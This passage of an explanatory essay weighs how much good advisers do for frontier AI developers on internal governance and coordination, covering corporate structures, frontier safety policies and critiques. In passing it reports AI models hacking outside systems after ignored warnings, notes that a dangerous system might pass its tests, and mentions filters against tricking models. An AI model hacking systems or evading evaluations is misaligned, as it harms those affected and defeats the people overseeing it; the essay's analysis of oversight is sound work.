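# How much good advising AI companies on governance and coordination can do

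## What it means to advise an AI company

Advising an AI company on governance means trying to improve its decisions about powerful AI systems through persuasion and expertise, without legal power to compel the company. Advisers include lawyers, academics, staff of nonprofit institutes, independent testers of AI models and some of the companies' own employees. They advise on how a company controls what it trains and releases, and on how it deals with its rivals. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe consider this among the most useful work anyone can do. Others think the companies follow only the advice that requires no sacrifice, or that advisers make a dangerous business look respectable.

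### Which companies, and why so few

The advice goes to developers, the companies that train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Five American developers have the most computing power: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, with about 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million.

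Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier of AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company at the frontier has to pay for many experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, as well as for the final training run. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, it found that the final run took only a small share of each company's research computing.

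Companies further back can avoid much of that expense by reading the leaders' publications, picking up rumours and training on text that the leading models produce. This helps to explain how developers with a fraction of the computing power stay close. In October 2026 a model from Z.ai ranked first in hacking skills among open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in those skills. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the leading Chinese developers as frontier developers in principle, though its estimates do not yet cover them. An adviser who persuaded all five American companies would still have missed these Chinese developers.

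### Two subjects of advice

Internal governance is the set of rules, bodies and people that decide what a developer trains, releases or halts. An adviser on internal governance asks who can stop a training run, and whether that person reports to someone who wants the product released soon. The adviser also asks whether the board hears about worrying test results, who tells them, and which results trigger which safeguards. Developers answer the last question in a frontier safety policy, a published statement that ties dangerous capabilities to protective measures. Anthropic calls its policy a responsible scaling policy.

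*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, collected the tools that researchers had proposed for this purpose. They include an internal audit team, an ethics board, authority for the board of directors to pause research, and a channel for outside scientists to review a system. Another is the "three lines of defence" model used in banking, in which the staff who take a risk manage it, a separate risk team checks them, and auditors check both.

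Rival developers coordinate when they adjust what they do based on what the others do or promise. They might share incident reports, adopt the same tests, or agree on limits that none of them will cross. Maas also lists some more exotic arrangements. Developers could lend engineers to one another so that each can see whether the others keep their word, or agree to pause whenever tests of a model reveal a hazardous capability. They could also adopt an "assist clause", a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building very advanced AI safely and to help it instead.

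To succeed, advice on internal governance needs only one company to agree, while advice on coordination needs several to agree at about the same time, and each will want some way of checking on the others. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026) similarly wrote that a developer acting alone can strengthen its safeguards, slow its work where necessary and publish evidence about risk, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

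Governance and coordination overlap. Stein-Perlman (2023) notes in *Ideas for AI labs*, a reading list of proposals for developers, that transparency makes coordination possible. A company that keeps good internal records of what it trains, and lets outsiders see them, can offer evidence to a suspicious rival.

### The channels

The cheapest way to advise a developer is to publish a proposal. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, published a survey of expert opinion on good safety practice, with 100 ideas for developers in it. Stein-Perlman called it the best collection of its kind. Publishing requires nobody's permission, and for the same reason nobody at a developer has to read the result. One reader of Stein-Perlman's list replied that busy people would much sooner read three or four short pieces than a comprehensive catalogue.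 (Stein-Perlman answered that he had written it for researchers.)

In private consultation, a company with a decision to make asks for help. Anthropic did this when it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, law professors from Yale and Harvard and lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini helped draft the structure and then "red team" it, or attack it to find its weak points. Such consultants can shape a document before anyone has a stake in defending it, but the public seldom learns which of their recommendations the company declined.

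Serving on a board can also be a form of advising. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across the company, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's own board. A director has more power than the word "adviser" suggests, since a vote carries some legal power, but a single director can rarely outvote the others and mostly has to persuade them.

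An advisory council is a standing group that advises a company's leaders, usually without a vote. Anthropic's Trust chooses directors and also advises the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee.

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or check its safety claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. More recently, METR staff have worked inside developers. Evaluators provide evidence as well as opinion, but they depend on the developer for access.

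Finally, an adviser can take a job at the company. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. His job was technical, but others join policy or governance teams, where they can object to a plan while it is still a draft. An employee sees far more than an outsider does, but also depends on the company for a salary.

Christiano has been an employee of one developer, one of the first five trustees of another's Trust, the founder of a research centre whose evaluators tested models, and a government adviser on testing models, and he is now a director of OpenAI's parent. Few people have the standing to use even two of these channels.

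### How advising differs from its neighbours

Unlike regulators, advisers cannot compel an AI company to make concessions, because the company does not need their consent. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said afterwards that "we secured concessions" (Claims Journal, 2026).

Campaigners attach consequences to a company's decisions. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed OpenAI's original plan for that reorganisation, published indicators for judging the company's conduct over the following year and warned that public advocates would notice a failure. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic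 harm. Unlike a plaintiff, an adviser generally needs the company's goodwill.

Technical safety research changes what a developer can do, for instance by finding a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users. Governance advice concerns whether the developer uses that method, who checks the result, and how a bad result affects the launch date.

In practice, the same people move between these activities, and the activities reinforce one another. Maas treats regulation, employee pressure, industry standards and changes to a company's charter as alternative pathways to the same decisions, which seems right. An adviser's success may owe a good deal to threats made by others, since executives may listen more closely to a governance expert when their company could be prosecuted.

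### To whom the directors answer

A corporation's board of directors appoints the chief executive and has final authority over large decisions, so advisers need to know whose interests the directors must serve. That depends on the company's legal form.

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of care and loyalty, to the corporation and its stockholders, and they often receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic concluded that every important mechanism of accountability in corporate law pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI are all part of ordinary corporations. Even there, a stockholder with a good argument may not get a hearing. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands. Meta resisted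 shareholders' proposals on child safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a form Delaware created in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit the company names in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

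The duty to balance is hard to enforce. Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over it, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of around $2 trillion, a holder of one millionth of the company has been able to bring a case. But the statute protects any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. A Delaware court applied that test in July 2026, in its first ruling on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations, and dismissed the claims against them. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving boards significant protection and flexibility.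 (Amy Simmerman was one of the lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Trust.) So the form allows directors to choose a costly precaution without much fear of their stockholders, but hardly obliges them to choose it.

Both companies have therefore placed another body above the board. The OpenAI Foundation held only 26% of OpenAI's stock after the reorganisation, but OpenAI's *Our structure* says it has special rights to appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time. Unusually, the company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain. These powers may add little independence, however. Transformer's *What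 you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the Foundation's board and the company's board were almost identical at the outset, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

Anthropic's upper body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects a majority of the directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to act through the directors it chooses. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the voting power on most other matters that go to a vote, including the election of the remaining directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Someone who wants to change Anthropic's conduct therefore has to convince trustees, directors and founders, any of whom might have the deciding say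 on a particular issue.

### Who the advisers are

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) works mainly on institutional design, such as how to set up an ethics board or why a developer needs internal auditors. The Institute for Law & AI supplies legal research. METR tests models and has helped work out what a frontier safety policy should contain. Apollo Research also evaluates models and has written on how audits of AI companies could reduce risk, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has adapted methods from cybersecurity to frontier models. Commercial law firms draft the charters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works on coordination, but the developers set it up, so it is more a meeting place than an independent adviser.

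Apart from the law firms and the industry body, these are small organisations. They compete with governments, campaign groups and technical research teams for people who understand both the technology and how institutions make decisions. Donors likewise choose between funding this advice and funding those other groups. The question is whether advising a handful of companies, which can ignore the advice, is a high-value use of these people's time or donors' money.

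## The case that advising a few companies is worth a great deal

People who think it is usually start with how few people make the decisions. Allan Dafoe, the founding director of GovAI, used to give informal advice to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the chief executive and a co-founder of DeepMind, and then left GovAI to work for them. He explained the move in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. At turning points in history, he said, a great deal depends on who is in the room, what they are like and which ideas they have brought with them. An adviser can supply the ideas. Dafoe joined the company because he would understand its decisions better from inside and could reach many more of the people who made them. (He also praised the wisdom of Hassabis and Legg, who were by then his bosses.)

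Dafoe had earlier written his thesis on technological determinism, the view that nobody's choices much alter the course of technology. The theory seems to leave advisers little to do, and Dafoe accepts a good deal of it. If one group gains a military or economic advantage from a new technology, others must adopt it too or lose out, and the system may counteract any resistance to that pressure with equal force. He concludes that people should work where the system will not cancel their effort. Advising a company to give up the race on its own would meet enormous resistance, but advice about who must see a worrying test result before a launch might meet very little and could still matter.

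### Decisions that outsiders hardly see

A developer usually uses its best models in its own business before it sells them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice, predicts that the most advanced future systems will all start out this way, and it found hardly any governance of such use. Customers don't see in-house use, so they can't complain about it. The in-house version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and may let those versions read the company's code, change it or start new training runs.

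Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules, three enacted and one proposed, dealt with such use as of January 2026:

- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Developers must send regulators summaries of the risks, without the test data behind them.
- Under the European Union's rules, a developer decides for itself whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.
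- A bill before the US Congress would have allowed enforcement only once a company released a system to outsiders.

Such laws do give regulators some information. California's gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York's gives them 72 hours. But by the time a report arrives, the company has already decided how much access to give the model and who should watch it. Kwon and Casper want lawmakers to close the gaps. Until they do, an adviser the company trusts is one of the few outsiders who can influence those choices.

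Laws also take years to pass, while a company can change one of its own rules as soon as its executives agree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow. He points out that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

### Why the advice has to come early

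Dafoe set out the argument about timing before he joined DeepMind. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) proposes a model of research in which researchers first build up assets, and a chief executive, general or diplomat later draws on them to make a decision. The assets include technical solutions, strategic insights and competent advisers whom the decision-maker already trusts. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written answers. If so, an adviser may still be useful even if nobody reads their reports, provided that the company consults them when something goes wrong.

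Dafoe's example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but nobody could have drafted a workable treaty then, because too much depended on espionage, technical details and the negotiators' personalities. People could still prepare by becoming knowledgeable and trusted. The example also counts somewhat against his argument. Robert Oppenheimer and other brilliant experts did help produce a serious plan, but the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, then distorted it and argued for it badly, and the attempt failed.

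How strongly this favours AI companies over other institutions depends on what one expects AI to become. Dafoe argued that if a machine far more intelligent than people will emerge quickly from one of a few groups, the priority is to help those groups have the best possible culture, organisation and safety expertise. But if AI changes the world as electricity did, through countless uses by armies, employers and governments, then the danger and the chances to reduce it are spread over many institutions. Dafoe did not know which picture was right and wanted people working on both. Someone confident of the second should find the case for advising developers much weaker.

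### Karnofsky's list

In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky published a list of recommendations, *What AI companies can do today to help*, on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. The list includes measures that most people worried about AI would name, such as more safety research, strong security against theft and fewer flashy demonstrations. Karnofsky also expected that a developer would one day have to do something good for the world but bad for its profits, such as shelving a lucrative model, and his governance advice was to prepare the company so that it could. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and owned equity in both.

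He began with who has the final say in a company. He warned that an ordinary corporation could be sued for holding back a profitable AI system, even one that risked global catastrophe. A developer could avoid this by becoming a public benefit corporation or by putting a nonprofit in control, and it could look for directors able to make hard decisions well. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since adopted versions of this advice, though a nonprofit already controlled OpenAI when he wrote.

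Karnofsky also wanted companies to rehearse major decisions, such as when to stop training more powerful models, whom to tell if they believed they were building something dangerous, and when to go to the government. Another was whether to use AI systems that could do most of what people can do for safety research or for building still more powerful systems. He suggested practicing on the smaller dilemmas developers already face, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough or which outside researchers should get access to a model, with advisory boards or internal task forces considering the effect on the world as well as on the company.

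A chief executive who cancels a product worth billions will also face objections from shareholders, including employees whose savings depend on the company's value. Karnofsky advised companies to choose investors and staff who would accept such a decision, and to warn them early that it might come. Anthropic could do this in 2023, when it was privately held. Now that anyone can buy its shares, it can no longer choose its investors, so this is one recommendation that had to come early.

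Finally, a company can state in advance how it would handle a dangerous situation, such as how it would judge that a model had become too dangerous to develop further. Karnofsky thought such commitments should generally not be binding, because nobody can predict the future well enough to write binding ones. He still expected them to help, because when profit and safety conflict, people inside the company who favour caution can point to what it has already promised.

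Karnofsky wrote that when a company presents a decision as being for humanity's benefit, he often asks whether a wish to sell more products would justify it just as well. Training a chatbot to avoid abusive language does poorly on this test, since customers want that anyway. The same question applies to an adviser's successes. Karnofsky said that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each item on his list. That makes the list realistic, but the companies may have made those efforts without advice.

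### How a practice reaches rival companies

However well one developer behaves, its rivals can still cause a catastrophe, so the case for advising a few companies depends heavily on good practices spreading. Karnofsky discussed this problem in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. By then he had joined Anthropic to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He was also married to the company's president, and said he was not a neutral party. He described three ways a careful company at the frontier can lower the risk elsewhere.

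Karnofsky is most excited about taking a safety measure, making it cheap, and then getting other companies to adopt it. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder for a user to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic first had to make them work, then had to put even more effort into making them cheap and practical enough for others to copy. In a review of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some other developers had since adopted similar filters against help with biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks an adviser inside a company is well placed for this work because the adviser can propose a far-fetched idea, find the many ways it fails, and fix them.

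The second route is reputation. If a company attracts better recruits because people consider it responsible, its rivals have a reason to become more responsible too, and may invent precautions that the first company never thought of. The third is information. A developer can see how its models behave in tests and how millions of people use them, and it can help governments and the public by publishing what it finds, even if no rival changes anything. None of the three routes requires an agreement between companies, which matters because Karnofsky doubts that most of them want to slow down.

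Karnofsky's favourite precedent is a campaign for cage-free eggs. Advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to sell only eggs from cage-free hens. Once a few had agreed, many others followed, and Karnofsky estimated that perhaps half or more kept their word. He considers it the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had run. New laws might have achieved more, but companies were far easier to persuade than legislatures. The campaign worked because the change cost the companies little and still did the animals some good.

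A sceptic might not give this precedent much weight, since the grocers gave way to protesters and bad publicity, and an adviser brings neither. Karnofsky partly agrees, because he thinks AI companies are bigger than the food companies and more willing to ignore protests. But he also expects more of the work in AI to be deciding what to ask for and making it practical, which is a job for advisers. The precedent seems to support combining advice with pressure more than it supports advice alone.

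### Whether partial success counts

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, raised the worry that the most reckless company might determine the outcome whatever the others do. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky answered that the side with more resources usually wins. The police must obey many rules that criminals ignore, yet most countries have a reasonable degree of law and order. If the three leading developers took even moderate precautions, their AI systems could help detect and stop dangerous systems built by others. He admitted that biological weapons might be an exception, and that the argument fails if the reckless company is in the lead.

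Others think a developer must get perhaps a hundred things right to be safe, so a company that improves from forty to fifty has gained nothing. Whether they are right matters a great deal for advisers, who mostly achieve small improvements. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. But he also sees no way to get the risk down to a low level unless governments act, and he presents work on companies as a way to improve the situation in the meantime.

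Advice may help even at a careless company. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines a developer where only ten employees worry about losing control of AI, and they have a minimal budget to address it. He thinks these ten could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful, and that outsiders could help by doing research they can use. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats their position as a negotiation. Valuable employees can threaten to quit, but the company will concede only so much to keep them, so the employees should ask for the changes that add the most safety relative to the burden on the company. An adviser who knows which changes those are can improve safety without persuading the company to concede more.

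### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the effect of reputation a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety rather than cutting back on it because their rivals do, as in a race to the bottom. A race to the top means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting market forces push other companies towards it. Amodei has since had to correct the misunderstanding that it means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

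Much of the pressure on companies to adopt a practice comes from job candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and a company that hears the same explanation from several of them learns that its own policy is losing it recruits. Amodei reports similar effects with customers and the media.

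This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, so it warrants some caution. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, calls the dynamic "cool" but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. The dynamic is also of limited use for spreading governance advice, because candidates can only pass on practices they can see. A published safety policy or a well-known refusal to sell to certain customers can spread this way, but hardly anyone chooses an employer based on whom its internal auditors report to.

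The strategy also obliges a company to stay competitive. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a public exchange in which Amodei defended the strategy by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks it probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. He concedes that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but that by leading it also speeds up the whole field.

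Lawmakers can copy a practice as well. Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that call for similar documents. On this account, a few people who helped design a voluntary policy influenced the law on two continents. But Anthropic's own review is more mixed. The company had also hoped that the policy's danger thresholds would create agreement about the risks, and it found that they mostly did not, because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.

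### The reasoning as a sum

All of this adds up to an argument about expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, with the results added together. For advice to a developer, the sum looks like this:

Value = (chance that a company faces a choice that changes catastrophic risk) × (chance that advice changes the choice) × (chance that the change lasts) × (risk removed) − expected harm

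Take a small team that advises one developer for several years. The following numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Say there is a 0.3 chance that the company faces such a choice while the team is there, a 0.02 chance that the team's advice changes it, and a 0.5 chance that the change lasts. Say also that a lasting change lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.01, or one percentage point. Leaving harm aside for the moment:

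0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00003

The team has lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 3 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, even this small reduction has an expected benefit of 240,000 lives, which is a lot for a few people to achieve in a few years. People who also count the generations that would never be born get a far larger figure. Those who hold this view have already assumed that companies ignore most advice, so they are not much troubled by it.

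Multiplying the first three numbers, however, gives the team only a 3 in 1,000 chance of causing a lasting change that matters. Nearly every such team will fail, even if the case for funding them is sound, so a donor who looks back on ten years of failure cannot easily tell whether the funding was a good bet.

The answer also depends on four numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Dividing any one of them by ten cuts the total to 3 in a million. Two of them can't rise tenfold, because they are probabilities and would reach 100% first. The table shows how the total changes when each number rises tenfold, or to 100% if that comes first, and lists the dispute relevant to each number.

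| Factor | Invented value | Raised to | New total | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company faces a choice that changes catastrophic risk | 0.3 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Whether competition leaves a company any real choice |
| Advice changes the choice | 0.02 | 0.2 | 3 in 10,000 | Whether companies follow outside advice, and whether advisers stay independent enough to give it honestly |
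| The change lasts | 0.5 | 1 | 6 in 100,000 | Whether safeguards survive commercial pressure |
| Risk removed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 in 10,000 | Whether rivals follow, by imitation or by agreement, and whether competition law lets them agree |

If every factor takes its higher value, the total is 2 in 100, and advising developers is among the most valuable things anyone could do. If every factor is instead ten times smaller than its starting value, the total is 3 in a billion, or 24 expected lives. Two sensible people could disagree this much without either making an arithmetic mistake. Even a large total would not show where a donor's money should go without the same calculation for campaigning or drafting laws.

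The most hopeful combination is also less likely than it appears in the table, because the factors are connected. A choice that would remove a great deal of risk, such as halting a training run for a year, tends to be very expensive, so an adviser is less likely to persuade the company to make it, and the company is more likely to reverse it later. Cheap measures are easier to get adopted and keep in place, but they usually remove less risk. Karnofsky hopes there are many exceptions, measures that cost a developer little and still make its systems much safer, and a good part of the case depends on whether he is right.

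Expected harm still has to be subtracted from the total. With the starting values, even a 1 in 100 chance of making a catastrophe 0.3 percentage points more likely would cancel the benefit. Advice could do that much damage if it made a reckless company look careful, or if it helped a careful company speed up the race.

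## The case that advice is too weak or does harm

Some critics think companies will take an adviser's suggestions that cost little and ignore the ones that matter. In the sum above, they would put the chance that advice changes a choice close to zero whenever the choice involves a lot of money. Other critics think advisers do more harm than good. A person can hold both views, because an adviser who doesn't influence what a company does may still make the company look better.

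### The objection from incentives

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats frontier developers as ordinary businesses that have to maximise profit. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier models cost so much that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for them, and those backers want a return.
2. The backers can take their money and chips to another developer, so a company that puts anything above profit won't stay at the frontier.
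3. A frontier developer will therefore follow the advice that suits its business and evade or abandon the rest.
4. The measures that would most reduce the risk of a catastrophe are often bad for business.

The essay concludes that advice won't reduce the risk much, because developers have plenty of ideas about how to be careful but too little incentive to act on them. It criticizes special corporate structures, frontier safety policies and the companies' own governance teams, but exempts technical safety research, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.

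The favourite example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after employees threatened to leave en masse. Two of the directors involved, Toner and McCauley (2024), wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about self-governance but had concluded that it could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected their account of events. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, concluded that only government regulation could slow the technology down. Toner and McCauley failed despite having legal power, which seems a bad sign for advisers, who can only persuade.

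Still, dismissing a popular chief executive is about the most drastic thing a board can do. An internal audit team doesn't threaten anyone's shares in the same way, and a company that fought off such a dismissal might well accept an audit team.

A more recent case is closer to ordinary advice. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives had the information and did not act on it, as we would expect if the objection is right. But warnings that executives heed rarely make the news, so we can't infer from one such report how often they listen.

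To refute the objection, someone would have to show that a developer gave up a lot of money because outsiders advised it to, when no law, lawsuit or customer demanded it. Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models doesn't qualify, because Amodei presents it as the company's own decision. But the delay and the other costly decisions he lists do count against the second premise, because they show that a developer can evidently give up some profit and stay at the frontier, though nobody knows how much profit.

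Defenders of advising usually reply that weak advice takes little effort, so even a slight chance of success justifies it. This reply works well against the objection that advice usually fails, but less well against the essay's claim that advice fails in exactly those cases where it would remove the most risk. To answer that claim, defenders have to rely on Karnofsky's hope that some very useful measures require little sacrifice, or propose changing who makes the decision. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that developers' public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. A company would still have to accept advice to make such a team independent, but it may do so years before it knows which product the team will want to stop.

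### Google's nine-day ethics council

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions about its AI work, such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

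One council member quit within days, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders then signed a petition to remove James, whose past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

The quarrel over James drew attention away from less dramatic faults that might have ruined the council anyway. Strategic Finance's *The "Don't Be Evil" Company* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could understand Google's AI work in four meetings. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reports specialists' diagnoses. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness thought such a body needed the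 authority to reject projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted Google to publish how it chose members and what they were supposed to do. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, compared an ethics council with one philosopher to a legal council with one lawyer.

Jake Metcalf, a researcher on technology ethics, distinguished the daily work of reducing harm, such as running a tool that detects bias, from the judgement that a product is so harmful that the company should drop it. Companies, he said, are "amenable to the former, and terrified of the latter". An advisory body can be productive for years on the first kind of work without testing whether the company would follow its advice to drop a product.

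The council never gave Google any advice, so we can learn little from the episode about whether companies follow advice. It does show that an advisory body needs the trust of people outside the boardroom. The employees who got the council shut down had no advisory role, and in about a week they had more effect on Google than the council did. But they had asked Google to remove one member, and Google ended the whole council instead, so their pressure could stop a plan more easily than improve it.

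Piper proposed a board that would meet more often and make specific recommendations in public, with Google saying whether it had followed them and why. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) reprinted the proposal. Outsiders could then count how often Google rejected the board's recommendations, though the advisers would still have no power.

### Those who want a halt

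Some people think advice would be too weak even if companies followed all of it. Alex Amadori works at ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amadori argues in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that humanity will survive superintelligence only if governments restrict its development, and not just its release, across the whole world. The argument for a worldwide treaty is that nobody knows how to control such a system, audits and oversight can't supply that knowledge, and one developer anywhere would be enough to cause a disaster. On this view, improving the governance of a few companies wouldn't reduce the main danger.

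Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, made a similar complaint about a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of AI developers asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Soares's clause-by-clause criticism. Soares called the letter "softpedaling", asked how stronger oversight would solve the problem, and thought human security measures would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought it could not have been much more explicit without losing important signatories.

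The first premise most needs testing. If control methods kept working on models much more capable than the people checking them, good internal governance would be very valuable, because it would determine whether a company used those methods. A supporter of the treaty could answer that a system clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to pass the tests, which makes the premise hard to refute before it is too late.

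The best reply on behalf of advisers is that a treaty may never come. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a worldwide ban would need the Chinese government's signature too. And if governments did agree to a halt, they would need companies that keep good records and can prove what they are training. But Soares also worries that phrases like "security measures" encourage readers to think ordinary techniques can manage the problem. If he is right, weak advice does some harm.

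### Making the race respectable

AI developers need recruits, investors and a tolerant public, and well-known safety experts who work with a developer make all three easier to get. If the developer then builds powerful AI sooner, and the experts' work doesn't make up for the lost time, their help leaves the world worse off. Remmelt draws this kind of conclusion about researchers at the companies in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, and has criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs there. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at a developer, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

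The obvious response is that the companies would carry on without their advisers. In September 2026, when the New York Times published its article on the ignored warnings, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and it presumably wasn't relying on governance experts to attract them.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* rejects a similar excuse from developers. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product might cause human extinction, policymakers would notice, even if another company built the next model. An adviser who walks away sends a much weaker signal, though not always a negligible one. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, counts Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic among the reasons that concern about AI safety went mainstream in 2026, though Coxon could resign only because he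 had joined the company.

A less obvious version of the objection concerns which companies take the advice. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases P(doom)* is about research, but its premises fit governance advice at least as well:

1. Developers with more capable AI also improve their AI faster.
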